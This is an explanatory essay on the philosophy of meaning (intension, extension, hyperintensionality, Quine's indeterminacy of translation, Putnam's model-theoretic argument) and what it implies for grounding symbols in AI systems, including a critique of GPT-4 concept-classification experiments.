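# Grounded Meaning and Robust AI: Intension, Extension and the Semantics of Symbolic Systems

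## How does a term's meaning differ from the things it applies to?

The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply to it. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then apply to exactly the same animals, so they have the same extension. They still differ in meaning. A heart pumps blood and a kidney filters it, and nobody could find out that the two organs always go together just by thinking about the words. The example comes from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which says that the two terms are "perhaps" alike in extension. The "perhaps" is fair, because the example works whether or not the supposition is true of real animals.

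Philosophers and logicians worked out this distinction for human language and mathematics, but it also applies directly to artificial intelligence. Designers can check that a program applies a symbol correctly to every case they have collected, but this covers only part of the symbol's extension. The program may pass the check without following the condition the designers had in mind, and it may then misapply the symbol to a case unlike the ones they collected. Researchers who work on grounded meaning therefore hope that a system whose symbols connect to what they stand for will also be more robust, meaning that it will keep working when circumstances change.

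The distinction has had several names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, the *Port-Royal Logic* used words that translate as "comprehension" and "denotation", John Stuart Mill wrote of connotation and denotation, and Gottlob Frege of *Sinn* and *Bedeutung*, usually "sense" and "reference" in English. Rudolf Carnap chose "intension" and "extension". Intension, with an s, differs from intention, a purpose or plan, and from intentionality, the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the closest synonym for intentionality.

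### Frege's argument and the substitution test

The modern discussion starts from an 1892 paper by the German logician Frege. A name contributes something to the meaning of a sentence besides the object it names. Frege called this the name's sense, and connected it with the way the name presents the object. For example, the morning star is the last bright body to stay visible before sunrise, and the evening star is the first to appear after sunset. Both are the planet Venus. If a name's meaning were only its object, "the morning star is the morning star" and "the morning star is the evening star" would have the same meaning. They differ in meaning because anyone can accept the first without observing the sky, while the second was a discovery even for people who had watched the sky for years.

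In earlier work, Frege had proposed another solution, that an identity statement relates two signs and is true when both stand for the same object. By 1892 he had found this inadequate. Anyone can make any sign stand for anything, so a statement about signs alone would record only a choice of labels, whereas astronomers had discovered a fact about Venus. The same reasoning applies to descriptions of numbers. If the number were the whole meaning of "the number of the planets", then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, scientists could have found it by analysing language. People in antiquity believed that there were six planets, counting Earth, and after the discovery of Uranus in 1781 people believed that there were seven. Both groups knew what a planet is but were wrong about how many the universe contained.

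Frege extended the distinction to whole sentences. The reference of a sentence is its truth value, true or false, and its sense is the proposition it expresses. Sense also differs from the mental image or idea a word calls up, because these vary from person to person. An expression can have a sense but no reference. Frege's example was "the least rapidly convergent series", which a mathematician understands although no such series exists.

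This gives a practical test, which is to replace one term in a true sentence with another that has the same extension and see whether the result could be false. "The morning star is visible near sunrise" stays true if "Venus" replaces "the morning star". "George knows that the morning star is visible near sunrise" may not, because George may never have heard that the morning star is Venus. A place in a sentence where such a swap can change the truth value is an opaque context. "Believes that", "it is surprising that" and "it is necessary that" all create opaque contexts. A mathematician can replace 1 + 4 with 2 + 3 anywhere in a calculation without making a true statement false, but the same swap after "the child knows that" can make one false.

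Even a single adjective can create an opaque context. In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) considers a case where the Communists and the Maoists happen to be the same people. The alleged Communists and the alleged Maoists may still be different people, so even a complete list of the Communists doesn't determine who the alleged Communists are.

The test detects opacity but does not explain it. The reasoning is even circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because logicians forbid the swap in opaque contexts and recognise an opaque context by the failure of the swap. Frege's explanation was that inside "George knows that ...", words refer to their usual senses instead of their usual objects. Since "the morning star" and "Venus" differ in sense, the swap is not guaranteed to be safe. On this account, a word's reference shifts with its surroundings, and it shifts again with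 each added layer, as in "Mary believes that George knows that ...", without end. Carnap thought this too serious a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out the alternative, in which every expression keeps one extension and one intension wherever it occurs, and swapping terms with the same extension is legitimate only where extension alone matters.

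### Intensions as functions

Carnap gave a formal theory of intension, which Frege had not done for sense. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap takes the extension of a predicate to be the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension to be the property it expresses. Two predicates have the same intension when the rules of the language guarantee, without appeal to facts, that they apply to the same individuals.

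Carnap used state-descriptions to make this distinction exact. A state-description is a set of sentences that contains, for every atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation but not both, so it describes one complete way things could be. A sentence is logically true if it holds in every state-description. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the true state-description but to different beings in some others, so their intensions differ.

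Later logicians mostly work with possible worlds in place of sets of sentences. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Let *W* be a set of possible worlds and let *D* be a domain, meaning a set of individuals. The definition for a one-place predicate *P*, a predicate that is true or false of individuals taken singly, is then:

- the intension of *P* is a function *I* from *W* to the subsets of *D*;
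- the extension of *P* at a world *w* is the subset *I*(*w*).

Lewis, who credits the approach to Carnap, used a function to represent meaning because of what a meaning has to do. Which things a noun applies to depends partly on its meaning and partly on how the world is. The meaning determines how the noun's extension depends on the world, and a function specifies that kind of dependence. The function doesn't have to be one that anyone can write down as a simple rule.

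In a small example, the domain contains only one dog, one frog and one jellyfish, and there are three worlds, of which *w*₁ is the actual one. In *w*₂ the jellyfish has a heart but no kidney. In *w*₃ the frog has neither a heart nor a kidney.

| World | "creature with a heart" | "creature with a kidney" |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (actual) | {dog, frog} | {dog, frog} |
| *w*₂ | {dog, frog, jellyfish} | {dog, frog} |
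| *w*₃ | {dog} | {dog} |

Each column is an intension, and each cell is an extension. The two columns agree at the actual world and differ at *w*₂, so the predicates have the same actual extension but different intensions.

A column and a world together determine which animals the predicate applies to, but knowing which animals it applies to in one world doesn't determine the column. Three individuals have eight subsets, and an intension picks one subset for each of three worlds, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible intensions. Knowing the complete extension at *w*₁ leaves 64. Knowing it at *w*₃ too leaves eight, one for each subset the predicate might apply to at *w*₂, and these include both the heart predicate and the kidney predicate. In general, with *n* individuals and *k* worlds, 2 to the power *n*(*k* − 1) intensions share any given actual extension.

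A person can grasp a term's intension without knowing its actual extension. To know the extension, they must also know which world is actual, and that can take empirical work. Carnap's example was whether the novelist Scott belongs to the class of human beings. The rules of the language fix what "human" means, but someone has to observe Scott to find out whether the word applies to him.

The intensions of names and sentences are also functions, from worlds to individuals for names and from worlds to truth values for sentences. The intension of "Every creature with a heart has a kidney" gives true at *w*₁ and *w*₃ and false at *w*₂. "Pegasus" names nothing at our world, so Lewis allows its intension to have no value there. Lewis also thought that a world alone was not enough input, because the truth of "Today is Tuesday" depends on the day as well as on the facts. *General Semantics* therefore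 replaces the bare world with a package of eight items, among them a time, a place, a speaker and an audience. Worlds alone are enough for most purposes here.

### Differences that possible worlds miss

The functional definition assigns the same intension to some terms that differ in meaning. A triangular figure has three angles and a trilateral figure has three sides. A closed figure with straight sides must have three angles if it has three sides, and vice versa, so among such figures the two predicates have the same extension in every possible world. They therefore have the same intension under this definition, although one is about angles and the other about sides. The same problem arises in arithmetic. "7 + 9" and "16" both pick out 16 in every world, yet a child can know that 16 is 16 without knowing what 7 + 9 is.

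Two expressions differ hyperintensionally if they have the same extension in every possible world but differ in meaning. M. J. Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975 for places in a sentence where even logically equivalent expressions cannot always replace each other without changing whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) reports that the word's use has since widened to cover necessary equivalence of every kind. Belief is the standard example. If believing something were just a relation to the set of worlds where it is true, then everyone who believes that Rome is in Italy if Rome is in Italy would also believe Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are true in every world. Carnap had noticed this problem in 1947. He classed "it is necessary that" as an intensional context, where expressions with the same intension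 are always interchangeable, and found that belief sentences are neither extensional nor intensional in this sense.

The usual repair is to build more structure into meanings. "Snow is white or it isn't" and "Grass is green or it isn't" are true in every world, so they share an intension, but their parts do not. Lewis therefore identified the meaning of a compound expression with a tree that has an intension at every node. Two compounds are synonymous only if their trees match at every node, an idea close to one of Carnap's. This separates "7 + 9" from "16", because the first has parts that the second lacks. It may also separate too much, since a double negation no longer means the same as the plain affirmative, a result Lewis accepted. The repair does not help with single words, because two words with the same intension still count as synonyms. "Triangular" and "trilateral" differ in meaning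 only if they are first analysed into "three" plus "angle" and "three" plus "side", which is roughly the treatment Lewis suggested in 1986. The Czech logician Pavel Tichý went further and took meanings to be procedures, so "1 + 4" and "2 + 3" differ in meaning because they prescribe different procedures.

Some philosophers deny that there is a problem to fix. Robert Stalnaker proposed that a person who does not believe a necessary truth has failed to see which proposition the sentence expresses. That may be right for a long, tangled sentence, but it is hard to accept for a mathematician who wonders whether every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, since the mathematician understands the words and grammar as well as anyone does.

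Timothy Williamson raised a different objection in a debate with Kit Fine at Oxford in March 2026. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, while "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. But "furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same plant, and Williamson says they have the same meaning, so the sentences must have the same truth value. He argues that people hear a difference because only the first would be a helpful answer to a question. He suspects that many supposed hyperintensional differences have the same source, and adds that possible-world semantics is simple and known to be consistent, while very fine-grained theories run into paradoxes that take work to avoid.

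Fine (2026), in *Hyperintensionality*, gives an example that does not depend on "because". "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" are true in exactly the same worlds. If we tell Johnny that he may have ice cream, he could reason that this is the same as being allowed ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate. Since anyone allowed to do one thing or another may choose between them, he could then take the chocolate too, which nobody meant to allow. Fine's explanation is that the two sentences differ in meaning, because one fact could make the first true, while either of two facts could make the second true. Fine grants that there is a case for the opposing view. Still, Williamson's point about helpful answers does not easily apply here, because nobody is answering a "why" question.

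The dispute may matter less for machines than it does in philosophy. A program that finds triangles by counting corners and one that counts edges agree on every possible perfect figure, but they may disagree about a drawing with one corner rubbed out. An engineer has to care about that difference whether or not it belongs to meaning.

### Symbols, networks and models

A symbolic system is a program that stores expressions and manipulates them by rules that depend only on their form. Its sentences about a subject make up a knowledge base. If these include "every creature with a heart has a kidney" and "Rex has a heart", the program can derive "Rex has a kidney" without contact with Rex. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network that has learned to sort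 photographs into "dog" and "not dog" usually contains no sentence stating its condition for being a dog. It has learned from a sample of the extension, namely photographs that people labelled.

Logicians use models to describe what symbols stand for. A model is a domain of objects plus an interpretation, which assigns an object, a set or a relation to each symbol. Baggio (2025), in *Meaning*, gives the example of "Engines emit CO2", which is true in a model where "engines" stands for fossil-fuel motors and false in one where it stands for electric motors. A model *of* a sentence is one in which the sentence is true, and the sentence need not make sense to anybody beforehand. In Encyclopedia.com's *Model Theory*, a logician interprets Lewis Carroll's "The mome raths outgrabe" by picking one set to be the mome raths and another to be the things that outgrabe. The result is a model of the sentence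 if and only if the first set lies inside the second.

A list of sentences can have many models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* lists four short axioms about addition, zero and minus, whose models mathematicians call abelian groups. The whole numbers, positive and negative, are one such model, and the hours on a clock face are another. In the example of the three animals, each row of the table is a model on its own, because it has a domain and assigns a set to each predicate. The full table is the richer kind of model that intensional logic needs, which adds worlds and has an assignment for each one. Engineers also call a trained neural network a "model", but in an entirely different sense.

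Defining a program's symbols with more symbols does not by itself give them meaning. Lewis raised a similar objection to a theory in linguistics that explained English sentences by translating them into the "semantic markers" of an artificial language, which Lewis called Markerese. A person can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true, just as a person who knows no Latin learns nothing from a translation into Latin.

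Lewis also distinguished two tasks: describing possible languages as abstract systems that pair symbols with parts of the world, and describing the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language a person or population uses. *General Semantics* deals almost entirely with the first task, as does the definition of an intension as a function. With three animals and three worlds, the definition yields 512 functions, but it does not explain why a symbol inside a program should have one rather than another.

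## Can examples or axioms settle what a term means?

Observing which things people apply a word to does not always settle its intension. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagined two linguists studying the speech of Karl, a German. They agree on everything to which Karl would apply the word "Pferd", but one translates it in the dictionary as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both entries have the same extension, and nothing Karl says about any actual animal could count against either.

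Carnap was answering Quine, who accepted that linguists can discover extensions but thought intensions too obscure for science. As Carnap understood this view, the linguists may prefer "horse" because it is simpler, but no fact makes either entry wrong. Carnap thought one entry was wrong, and that the linguists had not yet asked Karl the question that would show which.

### Asking about possible cases

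The linguist still needs to ask Karl about an animal that does not exist. The linguist can describe something like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, point to a real horse and describe the change, or show Karl a picture. If Karl would call such a thing a "Pferd", his answer supports "horse or unicorn", and if not, it supports "horse". He can answer without believing in unicorns. As Carnap observed, people discuss unreal situations all the time when they compare plans or talk about dreams and fairy tales.

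Any logically possible case can serve as a test, even one that breaks a law of nature. If Karl believes that every creature with a heart must have a kidney, the linguist should still ask him about one with a heart but no kidney.

A second pair of dictionaries shows that a term's actual extension leaves out part of its meaning. The usual German–English dictionary translates "Einhorn" as "unicorn" and "Kobold" as "goblin". Suppose that another swaps the two translations. None of the four words applies to anything, so the paired words have the same extension in both dictionaries. If linguists could discover only extensions, they would have no reason except tradition to prefer the usual dictionary. Carnap doubted that anyone who had learned both languages from daily use would accept the swapped one.

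Questions about possible cases also reveal a kind of vagueness that actual cases do not. Karl can say whether the word "Mensch", or "human being", applies to almost any animal now living, but he may have no answer about a creature halfway between a human and a dog, or a human and a hawk. Carnap called this intensional vagueness and concluded that Karl does not completely understand his own word. Scientists reduce such vagueness by making rules. For example, early chemistry books listed many properties of water without marking any as essential, and chemists later took the molecular formula as the definition.

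The labels in a dataset can be vague in the same way. Every photograph in a collection may either clearly show a dog or clearly not show one, even though nobody has decided whether a wolf hybrid counts as a dog. If a program later has to classify a wolf hybrid, its designers have no settled answer to compare with its output.

To allow for vagueness, Carnap gave a predicate two conditions for each speaker, one for saying yes and another for saying no.

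### Quine and the untranslated language

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) agreed that questions about imaginary cases can distinguish "unicorn" from "goblin", and his concept of stimulus meaning distinguishes them too. The stimulus meaning of a sentence consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. Some patterns of light would prompt a speaker to assent to "Unicorn?" but not to "Goblin?", even if nobody ever sees them. So by 1960, Quine's argument did not depend on ignoring possible cases.

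The objection was that Carnap's linguist must already know some German to question Karl, such as the word for "horn". Quine therefore imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". After many trials the linguist establishes that people assent to the one-word sentence "Gavagai" in the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit".

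Even so, the linguist cannot conclude that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts still attached to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and a rabbit part, and anyone who points to the rabbit also points to them.

Counting can't settle by itself whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage", even though one rabbit has many parts and many stages. To ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", the linguist must first translate "the same". People's answers show that gavagais are rabbits if a certain local expression means "are the same", but rabbit stages if it means "are stages of the same animal". Quine held that the linguist could keep either translation throughout the language by adjusting the translations of other expressions.

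This is the indeterminacy of translation. Two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers would say in any circumstances and still give incompatible translations. In Quine's view, there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about" in choosing between them, so a linguist who chose one would not be risking even an undetectable mistake.

The argument also casts doubt on extensions. Carnap's linguists started from an agreed extension for "Pferd" and disagreed only about its intension. Quine says in a footnote that Carnap overlooked that knowing when speakers would use a word as a sentence does not determine what the word applies to. If Quine is right, the linguists partly supplied even the extension they agreed on.

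Quine also doubted that answers about possible cases reveal meaning alone. One example is the "Indian nickel", an old American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Shown a coin with the usual head but a different reverse, a novice may decide there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert will decide the coin is a fake. They answer differently because they know different things about coins, and Quine saw no general way to separate knowledge that a whole community shares from what its words mean. When Carnap told the linguist to ask Karl about cases that break the laws Karl believes in, he assumed Karl could set those beliefs aside.

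Quine gave no example of two complete rival translation manuals, explaining that the second would take as much work to write as the first. His thesis therefore depends on a general argument that the evidence is too limited to settle the translation. He also exempted part of language from the thesis. Patterns of assent and dissent are enough to identify a word for "not" or "and", and a sentence like "Red" is so closely tied to what people see that its translation can vary little.

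Carnap's test remains useful to anyone who shares enough language with the speaker to ask the question, and that includes most people who test software. They can give a program a drawing of a unicorn to find out whether its "horse" label covers unicorns, without first solving the gavagai problem.

### The robot and its blueprint

Nobody could inspect Karl's brain closely enough to predict the answers, so Carnap turned to a robot with a known design. It has three inputs:

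- Input A, an organ of sight, takes an object.
- Input B takes a description of a kind of object in the robot's own language, for instance as holes punched in a card.
- Input C takes a predicate.

The investigator uses A or B, never both at once. To ask whether "Pferd" applies to a particular animal, the investigator puts the word at C and the animal at A. To ask whether it applies to anything that fits a description, the investigator replaces the animal with a card at B that gives the description. The robot affirms, denies or abstains. It may abstain because it cannot see enough of the object or because the description leaves the matter open.

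An investigator could study the robot as a linguist studies Karl. The investigator would first show it objects at A and work out tentative intensions for a few predicates, then write descriptions with those predicates and feed them in at B, making sure no description contains the predicate under test. Carnap called this the behaviouristic method.

The alternative was structure analysis, which means using the blueprint and the laws of physics to calculate how the robot would respond. Carnap compared the two methods to two ways of finding out whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate from ten miles an hour. One is to drive it, and the other is to study the engine and calculate the answer.

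Structure analysis could show that, when predicate *Q* is at C, the robot affirms if and only if the object at A has property *F*, and denies if and only if it has property *G*. Objects with neither property make up the zone of vagueness. No finite series of trials can establish this result, because it covers every possible object. Carnap therefore held that analysing the blueprint was more powerful than watching the behaviour. The analysis also covers objects that nobody can supply, so an investigator with no unicorn to place in front of input A can still calculate how the robot would respond to one.

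This calculation fails in one kind of case, which is why the robot needs input B. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether a predicate covers liquid iron at 60 °F. Iron is solid at that temperature, and the calculation has to assume so, because otherwise it couldn't rule out the robot's own iron cogwheels melting. If the investigator then adds the premise that liquid iron at 60 °F is in front of input A, the premises contradict each other, so every conclusion follows and the calculation is useless. But a card that says "liquid iron at 60 °F" can exist, so the investigator can assume one is at input B without contradiction. The robot reasons from the description alone, and Carnap's investigator can calculate what it will conclude.

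The blueprint would settle the question about unicorns, but probably not the one about rabbits. "The robot affirms if and only if a rabbit is at A" and "the robot affirms if and only if a rabbit stage is at A" describe the same behaviour. In any case, Quine avoided looking inside speakers' heads, because language is a shared practice and people's nervous systems differ. He granted that a bilingual person's way of translating is somehow "in his nerves", but another bilingual might speak both languages just as the first does and still translate between them differently.

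Carnap assumed a blueprint from which an investigator could derive a condition such as "has property *F*". Engineers have the complete design of a neural network, down to the strength of each connection, but it is a very long list of numbers. In practice, turning those numbers into a condition that people can state is a hard research problem.

### A language model in the robot's place

In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Bradley Allen proposes building the robot from a language model, a neural network that continues text. The user gives the model a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model outputs whether the individual falls under the concept. In this way, the model would compute the predicate's intension.

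The test behind the proposal comes from Allen's *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (October 2023), which used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". Two of the planet definitions came from the International Astronomical Union (IAU), a draft of 16 August 2006 and the final version of 24 August, and the third came from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The definitions of "woman" came from the same dictionary, the philosopher Sally Haslanger and the Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. For each concept, Allen took 50 positive and 50 negative cases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and described each with a summary from Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote a rationale, which it was told to base only on the definition, and then answered "positive" or "negative".

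GPT-4's answers matched Wikidata in 96 to 98 out of 100 cases, depending on the definition. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. Allen judged that Wikidata was wrong in 12 of the 18 mismatches across the six definitions. For example, Wikidata listed a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star, as a planet, and GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions of a planet.

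These scores measure agreement with Wikidata, not whether GPT-4 followed the definitions. The final IAU definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun and to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, and only eight known bodies meet it. GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 planets in the sample, so in at least 41 cases it cannot have applied the definition as written. It may have read "the Sun" as "its star", or relied on what it had already learned about the word "planet". Yet one reason it gave for rejecting the brown dwarf was that nothing showed the object orbiting the Sun.

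The results for "woman" raise a similar doubt. On Haslanger's definition, being a woman involves systematic subordination because of how others perceive one's body. Short encyclopedia summaries seldom mention such subordination, but GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 positive cases. Allen did not investigate how much the instruction to use only the definition affected the results.

The program also differs from the robot in its inputs and outputs. Allen describes Carnap's investigator as giving the robot a definition, but the robot receives only a predicate, and the investigator must discover the condition the robot follows. GPT-4 worked from text alone, so it had nothing like input A. It also could not abstain, because the prompt told it to answer "negative" if it lacked enough information. In one rationale, about Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of Styria, Austria, GPT-4 concluded that the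 summary contained too little information to show whether she met Haslanger's definition. Carnap's robot would have abstained, but the program recorded a "negative", which counted as an error.

The later paper *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) deals with this last problem by having a language model report separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The model can therefore report neither, which corresponds to abstaining. It can also report both, so the logic that uses its reports has to be paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not imply every conclusion.

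The 2023 test also didn't settle anything like the dispute over "Pferd", because it drew its cases from a database about the actual world and gave GPT-4 no way to take in a description of another world. Allen suggests adding such a description as a further input. In *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024), Allen and Groth used the same method to check databases, again comparing definitions with recorded facts. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) came closer to Carnap's procedure. They had one copy of a language model look for counterexamples to a definition while another repaired the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, so anyone using a language model to test intensions would still have to check its answers about possible cases.

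### Permuting what the symbols stand for

If examples leave gaps, a designer can state conditions as axioms. "No horse has a horn" rules out the entry "horse or unicorn" for a reader who knows what a horn is. A program that contains only axioms starts without that knowledge. It has more axioms about "horn", but these use further words. The designer must hope that a large enough set of axioms fixes what all its words stand for together.

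The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that examples and axioms cannot settle what a term means. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, the simplest version of his argument needs only a permutation, or reshuffling, of the objects. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates it with three words and five individuals, but a knowledge base about three objects is enough.

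Take a dog, a cat and a rug. The permutation sends the dog to the cat, the cat to the rug and the rug to the dog. We then change what each symbol stands for to match:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *rex* | the dog | the cat |
| *tom* | the cat | the rug |
| *rug* | the rug | the dog |
| "is a dog" | {dog} | {cat} |
| "is an animal" | {dog, cat} | {cat, rug} |
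| "chases" | {(dog, cat)} | {(cat, rug)} |
| "is on" | {(cat, rug)} | {(rug, dog)} |

"Rex chases Tom" is true under the intended interpretation because the pair (dog, cat) belongs to "chases". Under the permuted interpretation, *rex* stands for the cat and *tom* for the rug, and the sentence is still true because the pair (cat, rug) belongs to the new "chases". "Every dog is an animal" also stays true, since the new set for "dog", {cat}, is contained in the new set for "animal", {cat, rug}. False sentences stay false too. "The rug is an animal" was false because the rug is not in {dog, cat}, and it is still false because "the rug" now stands for the dog, which is not in {cat, rug}.

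This works for every sentence of the language and for any permutation π of any domain:

1. If a name stood for an object *d*, it now stands for π(*d*). If a predicate applied to *d*, it now applies to π(*d*), and relations change in the same way, pair by pair.
2. A simple sentence such as "*a* chases *b*" keeps its truth value. The new pair belongs to the new relation exactly when the old pair belonged to the old one, because π never sends two objects to the same place.
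3. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth values of the parts.
4. A condition holds of *d* under the old interpretation exactly when it holds of π(*d*) under the new one. Since π reaches every object in the domain, the condition holds of everything under one interpretation exactly when it holds of everything under the other. The same goes for "something".

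Each of the three objects in the example has a name, so their six permutations give six different interpretations, five of them unintended. With ten named objects there are 3,628,800 interpretations. Adding axioms doesn't reduce the number, because any axiom that is true under the intended interpretation is also true under all the others. Even a list of every truth about the dog, the cat and the rug would leave all six.

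Axioms can still exclude interpretations with the wrong pattern, for instance one in which Rex chases Rex. Nicola Guarino later gave ontologies the similar aim of coming as close as possible to the intended models. For larger theories even the pattern may escape. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* cites the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that a first-order theory rich enough to contain arithmetic has models that differ in structure. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to objects.)

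In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argues that nothing so advanced is needed. A consistent theory has at least one model, and anyone can copy that model onto a different collection of objects if the collection is large enough. Lewis notes that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman anticipated this argument in 1928. A consistent knowledge base about a hospital would thus be true of a big enough heap of gravel, given a suitable interpretation. If an interpretation only had to make the axioms true, the knowledge base could hardly be wrong about anything except how many things there are.

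### Other possible worlds

So far the permutation preserves only what is true of the actual situation. One might hope that other possible worlds would expose it, just as the question about unicorns separated the two dictionary entries. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the argument to cover them. The example uses two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose extensions depend on the facts:

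| Situation | "cat\*" applies to | "mat\*" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

"A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. In the first situation, the starred sentence amounts to "A cherry is on a tree", which is also true there. In the second, it amounts to "A cat is on a mat". In the third, "A cat is on a mat" is false, and so is the starred sentence, which amounts to "A cherry is on a quark", since a quark is a subatomic particle. Our world is an example of the first situation, so "cat" could stand for cherries here without changing the conditions under which the whole sentence is true.

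We can extend that example from one sentence to a whole language by permuting the objects in every world. In the earlier table of a dog, a frog and a jellyfish, we can send the dog to the frog, the frog to the jellyfish and the jellyfish to the dog. "Creature with a heart" now applies to the frog and the jellyfish at *w*₁, to all three animals at *w*₂ and to the frog alone at *w*₃. "Creature with a kidney" applies to the frog and the jellyfish at *w*₁ and *w*₂, and to the frog alone at *w*₃. "Every creature with a heart has a kidney" is still true at *w*₁, false at *w*₂ and true at *w*₃, so it keeps its intension even though both predicates have new ones.

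A designer could therefore specify the truth value of every sentence in every possible world without fixing the intension of any predicate. Carnap's procedure avoids this problem at input A, where the investigator presents an object instead of a sentence. If the investigator presents the dog from the first example at A and enters "is a dog" at C, the robot should answer yes under the intended interpretation and no under the permuted one.

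### Causes, natural kinds and "just more theory"

Input A adds a causal connection between an object and a symbol. A natural reply to Putnam, then, is that "cat" stands for cats because cats, unlike cherries, cause people to use the word. Causal theories of reference develop this idea. Putnam answers, notably in *Models and Reality* (1980), that any account of how causes fix reference is itself a set of sentences, so it is "just more theory" that can be reinterpreted.

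If we add a camera signal to the domain of the dog, the cat and the rug, along with the axiom "Tom causes the signal", the permutation maps the signal to itself but makes *tom* stand for the rug. The new extension of "causes" must therefore contain the pair (rug, signal). The axiom is still true, even though the rug does not cause the signal, because "causes" no longer stands for causation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of Putnam's position, causality had seemed to anchor language in reality but becomes one more relation among many.

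Lewis, following Michael Devitt, replied that this confuses making the causal theory true with conforming to the causal constraint. The permuted interpretation makes the theory true but violates the constraint, because it assigns *tom* to something that does not cause the signal. Similarly, an axiom about a camera can be reinterpreted, but once an engineer installs the camera, light from the cat reaches it however anyone interprets the word "causes".

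Putnam can still ask what the word "causes" referred to when Lewis stated the constraint. Lewis concedes that a challenger can always win the debate this way, because any answer uses words that can be questioned in turn. The same tactic would defeat a correct account of reference, so Lewis does not take losing as evidence of error. He thinks the mistake is to assume that people make words refer entirely by what they say and intend. Putnam had written that "We interpret our languages or nothing does".

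For someone building a program, Lewis's side of this exchange seems stronger. Putnam was attacking a view about all of language, the realist view that even an ideal theory might be false. According to PhilPapers, he did not himself accept that reference is radically indeterminate, but used the prospect as a threat to opponents. An engineer who asks whether *tom* refers to the cat already has a language in which "cat" means cat. The permutation argument shows that axioms alone cannot make the connection, but it does not rule out that axioms and a camera together can. The camera might still respond to the wrong thing, such as the cat's collar. A trained system can also mix up its concepts and still give correct answers, a fault that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

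Lewis thought that causal theories often work, but that a description sometimes fixes what a word stands for without a suitable causal chain. Lewis preferred a different constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, which concerns the things that words might stand for. Most classes of things are arbitrary, but a few group things that are objectively alike, and these are more eligible to be what a word means. Eligibility comes in degrees. It is highest for the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, and a class is less eligible the longer its definition in terms of those properties. The class of cats needs a long definition, but a random assortment of objects needs a far longer one. On this view, the intended interpretation is the one that best balances the eligibility of its referents against the truth of people's theories.

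This gives a reason to reject many permutations. "Animal" should not stand for a class containing one cat and one rug if a more natural class is available. Other things being equal, "horse" is also a better interpretation than "horse or unicorn", which joins two unlike kinds. The constraint also makes error possible again. If the classes of gravel assigned to "patient" and "nurse" must be reasonably natural, the heap will probably fail to make the hospital's knowledge base true.

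Eligibility does less to settle what terms mean in a small knowledge base. Suppose we swap only the dog and the cat in the example with the rug. "Is a dog" then applies to the cat, "is an animal" still applies to both, and the cat chases the dog. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and the class of cats is as natural as the class of dogs, so eligibility gives no reason to prefer the intended interpretation. It might in a larger theory, where many more predicates would need a natural class after the swap. But many programs contain only a few axioms about each term.

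Eligibility does little to settle what "gavagai" refers to either. In a footnote, Lewis admits that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves", and says that a sensible realist will not demand perfect determinacy. This indeterminacy may be acceptable for rabbits, since a program that tracks rabbit stages will usually behave like one that tracks rabbits.

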